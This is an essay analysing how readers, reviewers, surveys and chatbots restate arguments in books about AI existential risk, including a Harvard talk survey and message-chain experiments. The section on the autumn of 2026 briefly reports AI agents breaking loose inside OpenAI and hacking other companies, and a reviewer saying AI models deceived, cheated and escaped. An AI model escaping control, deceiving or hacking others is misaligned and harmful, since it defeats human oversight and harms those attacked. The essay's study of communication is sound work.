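Readers who lost track of why an AI would use up the world's resources tended to supply a motive of their own. Huntington supplied efficiency, writing that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's numbers during training, "focuses on efficiency, and humans and human values aren't efficient". The book does say that keeping a sense of wonder isn't the most efficient way for a machine to get things done, but that is about how the machine pursues its goals. Huntington treats efficiency as what training selects for. His next sentence returns to "whatever" wants the training produced, so he keeps the book's reasoning but adds a step it didn't need.

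Williams explains well why nobody can read an AI's goals, and reports that a superintelligence would treat people as an irrelevance or a threat. Then he asks whether it would share the drive to maximise consumption, which he calls the default setting of American capitalism. The book doesn't give it that drive. An AI could use up resources in pursuit of another goal, just as someone might cut down trees to build a bridge without having any desire to fell trees. Williams also judges that the authors offer no *useful* suggestions for curbing AI research, but someone who hadn't read the book wouldn't learn from him that it proposes a limit of eight chips.

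Manny gave three versions of the argument in one review. He first called the book little more than an update of Nick Bostrom's paperclip story, in which a superintelligence told to run a paperclip factory turns the universe into paperclips. That story is closer to Russell's King Midas problem than to the book's argument about training. A few paragraphs later, Manny came nearer to that argument when he reported the book's claim that an AI's ethical behaviour is a thin effect of training over an alien mind. But he softened the conclusion to something an AI "could" do.

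A couple of weeks later he added an update. He had thought of a counterargument, in conversation with ChatGPT: a superintelligence could leave Earth alone and settle elsewhere in the solar system. Then he reread part of the book and found that the authors had answered this in a paragraph he had forgotten or never properly noticed. Earth may be only 0.2% of what is available, but why would the machine give up even that? He retells their comparison with a billionaire worth $100 billion who won't spend $50 million to save a threatened culture. (The sum is actually 0.05% of the fortune, which makes the billionaire look worse.)

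Manny misreads the book again in his last addition. He takes the authors to believe that every rational agent will always maximise its own power and wealth, whatever the harm to others, and he objects that few moral philosophers or religious leaders would agree. The authors claim that nobody knows how to make an agent that cares about people. Such an agent would have a reason to leave them room, so the argument doesn't require every rational agent to be selfish, and the book doesn't recommend selfishness. Like Williams, Manny thought the authors had given the machine the motives of rich people.

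### Readers of the older books

Five years earlier, in a Goodreads review of November 2020, Manny had restated *Human Compatible* very well. He explained that AI researchers allow for uncertainty about everything except what the software is supposed to achieve, and that Russell wants to make machines uncertain about that too. His example was a robot waiter deciding whether to bring dessert to a customer who said no but hesitated, kept looking at a neighbour's chocolate mousse, and had slightly high cholesterol. Manny also reported Russell's result that a robot with this uncertainty can choose to let its owner switch it off.

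The difference probably has more to do with his mood than his ability. In 2020 he was worried and urged moral philosophers to volunteer for "frontline service". In 2026, after three years of finding ChatGPT good at ethical reasoning, he came to the newer book "appalled" by what he called anti-AI hate speech. He already had a theory that people fear AI because they assume it thinks as they do. But Russell's argument is also easier to state than the newer one, which may explain part of the difference.

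The older books' claims depend on different conditions. Russell's applies if engineers keep giving machines fixed objectives, and Ord's applies if people respond to the risks about as well as he expects.

| Reader | Book | Conclusion | Conditions | Confidence | Reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manny | *Human Compatible* | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Lovelace | *Human Compatible* | Kept | Omitted | Kept | Omitted | Kept |
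| Goodreads member | *The Precipice* | Kept | Omitted | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Lovelace, who had learned of Russell from a *Guardian* podcast, gives the three principles and is careful to say that disaster is "not guaranteed". Instead of explaining how a machine with a fixed objective goes wrong, he repeats Russell's comparison with an asteroid due in 2069, which nobody would call too distant to worry about. Readers learn why people should prepare early, but not what they should be afraid of.

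Other readers drew lessons from *Human Compatible* that Russell didn't intend. One on NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers advance copies, recommended it as an "antidote" to fears of a Terminator-style takeover. Russell rejects the killer robots of the films, but he still thinks AI is dangerous. A reader on StoryGraph took the book as a worrying account of why nobody should try to build general-purpose AI at all, though Russell proposes redesigning AI rather than halting its development. That reader added "in my opinion", so they were giving their own conclusion rather than misreporting Russell's.

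Readers of *The Precipice* restated its argument more accurately than some professionals did. The Goodreads member in the table called Ord's figures best guesses and gave the main ones correctly. That review is on *Nad propastí. Existenční riziko a budoucnost lidstva*, the page for the Czech edition, which also shows reviews of the English one. Another member, Ryan Boissonneault, noted that an existential catastrophe need not be an extinction. A reader on LibraryThing's *Toby Ord* also distinguished threats to human potential from threats to human survival, a distinction that careers advisers who worked alongside Ord had blurred. Perhaps the readers kept it because they had just learned the term from the book, while people who use a term daily get careless with it.

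Whether readers agreed with a book had little to do with how accurately they restated it. In *Long-termism for beginners*, brainworm correctly reports that Ord ranks AI above every other threat, but "still can't get on board" with that. Matthew, in a one-star review on Goodreads, wrote that the three risks in Ord's book are nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, with "some pandemic stuff" added. But Ord rates engineered pandemics as more than 30 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as nuclear war or climate change. Matthew also said that nothing in the book was new to him, and he seems to have replaced Ord's ranking with the one he already knew.

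### Before and after the agents misbehaved

The news surrounding the newer book had changed by the autumn of 2026. In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe AI agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. In October, the American public radio station WFDD said in its introduction to *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) that the world "seems to be waking up" to warnings about rogue AI.

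Readers became more willing to believe the early steps of the argument. In 2025, cipher found plot holes in the story of Sable "big enough to put a data center through". In January 2026, Johnson asked why he should expect anything like Sable when Google's Gemini had only ever done what he asked. By September, Linß found it oppressive that so much of the story was realistic. In November, Williams stated as fact that AI models had proved capable of deceiving, cheating and escaping.

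The restatements didn't become more accurate. Neither Linß nor Williams mentioned that the argument is limited to present methods, which two of the four readers from autumn 2025 had included. The news may also have caused a new error. Linß writes that companies still have their agents under control, but that according to Yudkowsky and Soares this will *soon* be over. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say it will be soon, and Linß contradicts the "soon" later in the same review.

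Believing the early steps of the argument didn't persuade everyone either. Linß thought the book made important arguments for acting quickly. Williams, who ignored a free copy until people he respected recommended it, called the authors cocksure and the book polarising. There are only two restatements from that autumn, one by a journalist and one by a blogger, so any difference from the year before could be due to who wrote them.

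### What ratings can't show, and how far people read

Goodreads has thousands of ratings for each book. The averages below come from the star counts on its pages between March and August 2026.

| Book | Ratings | Average out of 5 | Written reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alignment Problem* | 5,353 | 4.33 | 618 |
| *Human Compatible* | 5,121 | 4.04 | 605 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 5,301 | 3.97 | 938 |
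| *The Precipice* | 5,103 | 3.94 | 636 |

*The Alignment Problem* has the highest average star rating, yet its Goodreads reviewers disagree about its subject. One called "all models are wrong" its core tenet. Another enjoyed most of it but felt cheated by the title, and thought a book about alignment would have been one-third as long. A third reviewer pasted in the publisher's description because it was accurate, and took away the old programmers' rule of "garbage in, garbage out". That rule doesn't fit Christian's pneumonia example, where the hospital records were correct.

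Readers can also rate a book highly and restate it poorly. Morgan Blackledge gave the 2025 book five stars, declared its disaster "a done deal" because of capitalism, and concluded that people should focus on AI safety research. The authors think people can still prevent the disaster, and that the research won't be ready in time. A reader called emma, who largely agreed with the premise, gave the book two stars and complained that the vast majority of the text was a science-fiction scenario. The scenario fills about 50 of the 233 pages, though the parables that open the chapters may have made it feel longer.

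Early raters are often a book's most enthusiastic readers. Three reviews on that page come from accounts with no other reviews. All three appeared within two days of publication and either urge people to read the book or praise it highly. The average rating was 4.03 by December 2025, and the ratings added between then and March averaged 3.88.

Many buyers also never finish. In 2014, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg proposed a rough estimate of how far they get in *The Wall Street Journal*. He called it the Hawking index, after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, a bestseller famous for going unfinished. Ellenberg averaged the page numbers of the five passages Kindle readers highlighted most, as listed by Amazon, and divided by the book's length. He reasoned that highlights should be spread throughout a book if people read to the end. Hawking's book scored 6.6%, Thomas Piketty's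 *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* 2.4%, and Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch* 98.5%.

Ellenberg offered the index as entertainment, and it has obvious flaws. The score depends on where an author put the quotable sentences. If the five favourite passages in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were all near the bold thesis on page 7, the book would score 3% even if every buyer had finished it. A novel with a stirring last page would score nearly 100% even if most people gave up halfway. The index also covers only people who highlight on a Kindle, and they tend to highlight passages they can see are already popular.

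Reviews have the same problem. Huntington's six page references average page 79, about a third of the way through the book, yet he gives the best account of the treaty, which comes near the end. Finishing the book didn't guarantee a good account either, since cipher read every page and never mentioned the treaty. But stopping early can still distort an account. If cipher had stopped a fifth of the way in, the only record of that reading would be the first post, which attacks a central thesis that cipher later accepted.

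## What surveys and experiments on audiences measure

The restatements above all come from people who chose to write about a book, which most readers never do. In a survey or experiment, researchers can choose the text and question everyone who saw it. Several have done this with arguments about AI risk, but they mostly asked how worried people were and didn't check whether anyone could restate the argument. Other researchers have tested restatement directly, but on subjects such as nuclear power and clinical trials.

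### A talk at Harvard

The nearest thing to a controlled test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a public lecture Soares gave about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He summarised the argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

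Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the audience's opinions before and after the event. About 180 people came, and the analysis covers the 89 whose two sets of answers could be matched. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies continue developing it largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

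The abstract reports the median, which rose from 50% to 70% and makes the change look larger. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only stay the same or jump to the midpoint of another range.

How far people moved depended on how much they said they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Same answer | Lowered it | Mean change |
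|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. All the groups had started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to weigh the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments, and only two of the ten changed their estimates anyway. People were also asked how familiar they were with the arguments only after the event, so those who had just been struck by a new one may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have before it.

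The audience was unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title, and their mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, which did not assume that companies would be unimpeded, gave a mean of 16.2%. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have felt that they ought to report more worry after listening to Soares for an hour. No comparison group heard a different talk. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin list most of these weaknesses themselves.

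The biggest gap for judging fidelity is that nobody asked the audience what the argument was. The measured effect would therefore include a newcomer who became more worried for the wrong reasons, but not an expert who could recite every step and whose estimate stayed at 5%. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, but the survey can't show whether they understood more or only felt surer.

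The probability question doesn't match the book's conditional thesis either, because the answer also depends on whether companies manage to build superintelligence. A listener could accept the thesis completely and still answer 5% if they doubted that companies would succeed.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. The question uses a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, and disagreement with it is hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* points out that the comparison itself might put people off, and that someone who disagrees might still support action on AI.

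### Articles, videos and single arguments

Earlier researchers had used larger and less committed audiences. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, showed each of 500 American and Dutch adults one of ten news articles or videos about AI. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The group also asked people, before and after, to name events that might cause extinction. On average, 40% mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher afterwards.

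The group called this a rise in "awareness", but its scoring rule inflates the result because it counted any increase as an effect and treated a decrease as no change. If 30% of people changed their answers at random, half of them upwards, awareness would appear to have risen in 15%. The mean estimate doesn't have this fault. But this study also had no control group, and one commenter warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general.

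A follow-up by the Existential Risk Observatory in April 2023 tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the mean estimate by 11 points, more than any other item. MacAskill thought the same article had helped to mislead a rich donor about AI safety, so it may also have misinformed some of the respondents. The survey had no question that could have detected this.

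Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested individual arguments in four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated it again. Grace calls the polls small and scrappy in her September 2024 report for AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

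In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same, even though many of them said they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young left the counterarguments out of the main poll of 500 people. In that poll, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's rule, the 20% would have been counted as more aware and the 15% would have been left out of the result.

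Grace and Young also included a dummy argument. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last for raising people's estimates, but third from the top for being compelling. One participant rated a real argument four out of five, yet lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. Such answers make it doubtful that people were responding to the content of the arguments.

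These polls included the question "Do you understand this argument?", but Grace's report gives no results for it, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. Grace and Young could easily have checked properly by asking people to write down the four short steps of one of the arguments from memory. That argument, set out in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is close to the one in the 2025 book.

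The first poll had only 40 participants, but if its pattern holds, people who know a book from its reviews will often end up less worried than before, because most reviews put objections next to the argument. This would happen even when the reviewer restated the book perfectly, so low belief among these people would not be evidence that the book's message was garbled.

### What people keep when they pass on a warning

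Psychologists have measured restatement with experiments based on the game of telephone. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, as the topic. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan and then discussed it with a second person, who then talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people.

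The researchers listed 61 pieces of information that came up and followed each one down the chains. In the example they describe most fully, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three reached the end in distorted form. People further down the chain added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Losses were heaviest at the start. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of being lost at each step, so about half would survive three more retellings (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

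The messages kept their alarming tone much better than their facts. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than worrying ones, so the messages became more frightening as they got shorter. Speakers who already considered triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and those who didn't tended to drop the worrying parts. Listeners' views then shifted towards the slant of the message they heard.

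Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, repeated the experiment in writing with 154 people. Seven chains passed on messages about nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven about food additives. Those at the start of each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Jagiello and Hills also conclude that negativity grew faster for nuclear energy, but their direct test found no significant difference in growth, so only the higher overall level is well supported.

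Each chain split in two at the sixth step. One new participant saw only the previous person's message, while another also saw the original articles. Seeing the articles cut the share of distorted statements from 61% to 20% but did not significantly change how negative the message was.

The Goodreads reviewer Manny similarly corrected one point after rereading part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but stayed as hostile as before. He is only one reader, but his case suggests that having people reread a book would correct their factual mistakes more than it would change their impression of it.

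Both experiments suggest that when most people know a book secondhand, its conclusion will spread further than its reasons. Someone who hears about Yudkowsky and Soares's book through a chain of three conversations should know that AI might kill everyone but have little idea why. The commenter was already in this position after one conversation with a terrified friend who couldn't explain the danger. The nine lay readers fit the pattern even though they had the book itself in front of them. All nine reported that everyone dies, but only five kept the reasons.

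The prediction about alarm is less certain. Both experiments began with balanced articles, which could become more frightening as people retold them, but a book that forecasts everyone's death can hardly become more so. Moussaïd and colleagues also ran computer simulations in which the message drifted towards the group's initial beliefs. This suggests that people who already fear AI will keep the book's certainty or add to it when they retell it, while people who think the idea is silly will tone it down or turn it into a joke.

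### What chatbots keep

Many people now ask a chatbot what a text says. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 chatbot summaries with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened claims by extending a result from the people studied to people in general, moving a past-tense finding into the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation. In one case, a trial had found that certain weekly doses of a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks, and the chatbot called the drug an effective and safe treatment option.

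DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 broadened the claims in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. Telling a chatbot to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim.

Two of the paper's comparisons are ratios of odds, and the differences in frequency are smaller. The paper reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the original abstracts to contain a broad claim. With the simplest instructions, 89 of 100 summaries contained one, against 20 of 100 abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many. The paper also reports that chatbots were "nearly five times" as likely as expert human summarisers to make such claims.

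All ten models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better. But dropping restrictions is the mistake that matters most for the 2025 book, because it reduces the book's thesis to the claim in its title. GPT-5 Pro, a later model that was given the whole book, made this mistake in its summary for MacAskill.

Lay readers may then read the claim even more broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" and asked how widely each one applied. On a five-point scale, lay people rated them about 0.3 higher than psychologists did and 0.5 higher than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. The American subtitle of the 2025 book, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, has the same unqualified form. Nobody has tested this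 on statements about AI, but if the result carries over, specialists will be more likely than newcomers to take the subtitle as referring only to AI "built with today's methods".

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts between copies of one chatbot, Gemini 3.0 Flash, for 100 steps, with each copy retelling the version it received. A short news story about library repairs went from 26 details to about nine, with most of the losses in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived, but the hedges usually disappeared within a step or two. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

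Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. All ten drifted towards the same moderate confidence. Unlike the human experiments, this result suggests that restatement should make Ord's rough guesses firmer and the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares weaker. But a hundred steps is far more than any book review goes through, and a chatbot told to share the important parts isn't doing quite the same job as a reviewer.

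Chatbots also add claims that are not in the source. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries of clinical trials on six kinds of faithfulness and found that the most common fault was claims with no basis in the trial record. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a summary in which a GPT model reversed a finding. It named Claude as the model closest to human writers, when the research had put GPT first.

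A chatbot may summarise a famous book from memory rather than from its text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had two models summarise 25 literary classics both from memory and from the full text. Summaries from the full text were usually more complete, but for a few works, such as *Ulysses*, those from memory often did better. The same two models judged the summaries, and they compared only completeness, not accuracy. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), a model asked about Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* described the television series instead. A chatbot working from memory could similarly confuse Yudkowsky and Soares's book with Yudkowsky's older articles, as McLauchlan apparently did.

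### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests how faithfully people restate the arguments of an AI risk book, but their methods could be combined to do so. Researchers could recruit people who haven't read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ask what they have already heard about it, and then randomly assign each person to read the book, a published review, a one-page summary or the title alone. Random assignment would remove the problem with the Harvard audience, because participants couldn't choose the text that suited them.

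The review group should get several reviews, both hostile and friendly, because a single review would show only how well that reviewer had done. The researchers would score the reviews and the summary before anyone read them. If a reader then wrote that the authors want to stop all AI research, they could tell whether the mistake was the reader's own or came from the review, much as Sumner and colleagues traced exaggerated news stories to press releases.

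Two weeks later, everyone would answer one open question about what the book claims, why its authors believe it, and what they want done. People would answer in their own words, because a multiple-choice list would remind them of steps they had forgotten. They would then answer specific questions, such as whether the book says that superintelligence will arrive soon, to distinguish people who had left something out from people who had it wrong.

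Two scorers would independently mark each answer without knowing what its writer had read. They would mark each of the five parts of a claim as "kept", "omitted" or "altered", using an answer key prepared beforehand from the book. Before scoring, someone would have to remove verdicts and insults, as Brand and colleagues did, and also giveaways such as the name Sable, which would identify many of the book's readers.

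The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 60% of the book group and 40% of the review group kept the conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94 people.

Four groups of that size would total fewer people than the Existential Risk Observatory questioned in 2022. The main difficulty is the reading time. At 240 words a minute, a 60,000-word book takes a little over four hours, and many participants would give up. The researchers would have to score everyone they had assigned to the book, including those who stopped early, because dropping them would leave only the keenest readers in that group. Including them would also better reflect how people read outside a study, since many buyers never finish.

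If participants restated the argument first and answered the Harvard question about probability last, researchers could measure both how faithfully each person restated the argument and how much they believed it. They could then check whether the people who restate it best are also the most worried by it. Giving these restatements to a second group as their only source would show how much of a book's argument is lost when people hear it secondhand.

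## Whether the books show that mass communication can be faithful

Nobody has run such an experiment, so anyone who wants to draw a general lesson from the four books has to argue from the published restatements. The argument needs four premises:

1. Each book has a definite message, so a restatement of it can be right or wrong.
2. The people who restated the books in print stand for the rest of the audience.
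3. Where their restatements lost something, the cause was that the book addressed a mass audience.
4. The losses weren't serious.

If all four premises are true, an argument about AI risk can reach the public more or less intact. Someone who thinks the books show the opposite also relies on the first three premises and rejects only the fourth, that the losses were minor.

### The book, its authors and their field

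Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's futurist movements, thinks the most important thing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is what Yudkowsky and Soares left out, and that reviewers missed it. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that the two want superintelligence once somebody knows how to control it, because they hope it will bring immortality, uploaded minds and the settlement of space. Torres's evidence includes a 2024 footnote in which MIRI wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". The book tells readers that humanity "could still decide not to build it", which sounds like a permanent decision.

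Torres adds that Yudkowsky and Soares use "humanity" and "extinction" in unusual senses. If our species died out after creating posthuman successors, most people would call that human extinction. On Torres's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't, because they count the successors as humanity. Torres quotes Yudkowsky telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he isn't concerned about being replaced by a better organism, but is concerned that the organism "won't be better".

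Torres is right about the authors' hopes, but the book's exact thesis is compatible with those hopes because it covers only superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's. MIRI had also been open about wanting a temporary halt, saying in a 2024 account of its strategy that the halt should last until humanity's knowledge had "drastically changed". *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, an essay by a new member of its communications team, includes the principle "We don't conceal our true intentions". That principle proves little by itself, but someone trying to conceal an intention would be unlikely to state it in a footnote on a public website.

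Torres's complaint is stronger when applied to people who know only the title, or a review that left out the limit to present methods. They could reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares want a permanent ban. That is Torres's own proposal, because Torres doubts that anyone could ever control a superintelligence.

The literary scholar Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, agrees that the book plays down its authors' transhumanism, the hope of using technology to surpass human nature. He thinks they did this to build a coalition against advanced AI. He rejects the transhumanism and finds parts of the argument unconvincing, but still wonders whether people should follow the advice to stop. He describes the authors more fully than the book does, so a reviewer who left out this background would be faithful to the book but tell readers less about its authors.

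The book's argument also differs from the views of most AI safety researchers. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is by a blogger who had looked forward to a clear account of why so many experts are worried and was disappointed. Collier writes that most people in the field have important disagreements with MIRI, and objects to colleagues who welcome anything that draws attention to AI risk. Collier thinks "details matter" because slightly different stories about how AI takes over lead to different research and different policies.

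In his reply to Bensinger under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures that each help a little. He thinks several other prominent researchers broadly share this view. A reader of the 2025 book would instead come away thinking that only a global halt can work.

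Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to speak for the field, so a reader who takes their view for a consensus has misjudged how widely it is accepted, not what the book says. The first premise therefore holds for three of the books if the standard is the printed text. It is less secure for *The Alignment Problem*, which has no single argument. But the conclusion is narrower, because even if every reader restated the 2025 book perfectly, they would all have learned one contested view of AI risk.

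### Most of the audience never opened the book

People who write about a book don't represent its whole audience. Even the social scientist who posted *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* already read Scott Alexander's blog, picked up the book because of Alexander's review, and wrote the post after seeing forum members wonder what outsiders thought. Most people who discuss a famous book have never opened it, and they leave no restatement to score for faithfulness.

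In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI divides its output into "rock" content, such as books and websites, which should stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as talk-show appearances and social media posts. It intends for people to hear about the danger on a talk show, look up the book, and then follow MIRI online for regular reminders, but many will stop after the talk show.

A made-up example shows how little the readers of a book affect what its whole audience knows. Suppose 100,000 people read the book and 2 million met it only through interviews and reviews. If 60% of the readers could state its conditions and 20% of the others could, the share for everybody would be

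(60,000 + 400,000) / 2,100,000 ≈ 22%.

If every single reader got the conditions right, the share would still be only 24%.

There are two replies to this. First, published reviews are part of the information available to the other 2 million. Reviews don't show what those people understood, but they limit it, since nobody can learn the book's conditions from a review that omits them. Second, many non-readers heard the argument from its authors. MIRI lists interviews with Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the science broadcaster Hank Green among its favourites. In an interview, an author can notice a misunderstanding and correct it, so some of these listeners may have had a better explanation than readers of reviews did.

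So the second premise is false as it stands. The restatements show what people could have learned from reviews and what a few unusually interested readers took from the books. The wider public's understanding is still unknown and could be better or worse than the reviews suggest.

### Specialists misread too

If a mass audience caused the losses, specialist reviewers should have made far fewer mistakes. The table sorts some of the errors scored in earlier sections by who made them. The specialists are Mowshowitz and Robinson in the first two rows, Collier and Transformer in the third, and Wiblin and colleagues in the last. The other column includes general reviewers and a few lay writers.

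| Error | Specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the 2025 book's "if" into a forecast | 1 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Dropped its limit to present methods | 1 of 2 | 5 of 7 |
| Changed its remedy | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Gave Ord's total as a chance of extinction | 1 of 1 | 3 of 9 |

The forecast in the last column is from Reason's first paragraph. These numbers are far too small to prove a difference, but they suggest that specialists are better on policy. They have no clear advantage on conditions and probabilities.

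Specialists can also misread an author's new work because they remember the old, a mistake newcomers can't make. MacAskill's short review of the book called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger told Shlegeris that the line hadn't stood out to him. He remembered MacAskill as an optimist, so he thought the phrase might be a polite way to describe a risk of one in 10,000. Shlegeris thought this was typical of MIRI. He said that when somebody gives a reason why things will probably be fine, people there often hear a claim that some plan guarantees it.

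Collier had a similar problem. Collier reconstructed MIRI's position from blog posts written mostly between 2005 and 2008, and judged that roughly the first two thirds of the new book presented the same position. The intelligence explosion was central to those posts. Harms knew the older work just as well, but he wrote in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. A newcomer wouldn't have had the older version in mind.

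So the books' intended audience can't be the whole explanation, but it may still explain why errors last. Collier and Bensinger each withdrew an overstatement in the comments under an essay after other specialists publicly challenged it. McLauchlan's confusion of *Time* with *The New York Times* would probably have been corrected within a day on LessWrong. Magazine reviewers rarely have such exchanges with people who know the text.

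The case against mass communication needs the third premise, but the optimistic conclusion does not. Without that premise, there is no reason to think that a smaller, better-informed audience would have restated the arguments more faithfully. If specialists lose nearly as much of an argument as everyone else, then addressing the public adds little to the loss, and most of it comes from restating a long argument briefly.

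### Attention without sympathy

A small loss of fidelity could still do a lot of harm. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes how this might happen. Its Awareness/Inclination Model places each person by awareness (how much they know about a movement) and inclination (how favourably they see it, or would if they knew more). "Publicity", such as a widely reported stunt, raises awareness. "Advocacy" reaches fewer people but improves their inclination.

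In his example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day, and will eventually level off at a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people at once but permanently put off 1% of those who might have joined. That looks like a bargain, because 1% of the present membership is only 100 people. But 300 recruits are worth a month's growth, so the stunt's real benefit is that the movement reaches every later size a month sooner. Over the twenty years after growth stops, the comparison is roughly

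gain: 1 month × 990,000 people ≈ 81,000 person-years

loss: 20 years × 10,000 people = 200,000 person-years.

The stunt destroys more than twice as much work as it creates. It would break even only if the effects stopped mattering about eight years after the movement reached full size.

Cotton-Barratt says that publicity is the better choice in some circumstances, such as when early work is much more valuable than later work, or when people's attitudes are very hard to change. MIRI believes that time is short, so in its view a larger movement in twenty years may be worthless. But under the model, advocacy is better when the work depends on political consensus, and MIRI wants a treaty among the major powers. People who disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive can therefore use the same model to reach opposite conclusions about the book.

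The model is a way of thinking, and nobody has fitted it to data. Cotton-Barratt wrote that his estimates for effective altruism were "basically pulled out of my head". In 2017 he added that he had ignored the difficulty of coordinating a large movement, which can make a small group of well-placed people better than a crowd. This difficulty weakens the case for any mass campaign, even one with a pleasant tone.

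Research on petitions supports the distinction between attention and help. In *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, Leach and colleagues (2025) found that outrage predicted how far petitions spread, but not how many people signed them. They also cite earlier work in which each additional negative moral-emotional word in posts on contentious issues was associated with 24% more reposts. Signing a petition is very different from supporting a treaty, so this is only a hint about how alarming books affect readers.

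The other evidence is anecdotal. The donor who told MacAskill that stopping AI was a dumb idea had heard of the proposal and disliked it. MacAskill also worries that people will give up, as some have over climate change, because a ban lasting decades looks impossible, and that they will accept dangerous trade-offs such as concentrating AI development in very few hands. But he is agnostic about whether the book does more good than harm. The newsletter Changing Lanes thought the book's tone would repel the officials it needs, citing a passage that calls nuclear holocaust "a bad day". A commenter was less sure, because politicians spend a lot of time on Twitter themselves.

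People could have any of these reactions without misreading. The donor had correctly identified what Yudkowsky wants, but not what the rest of AI safety wants. A movement can lose sympathy when an unpopular proposal is restated accurately, and gain it when the restatement is vague or mistaken.

### Warnings that attracted builders

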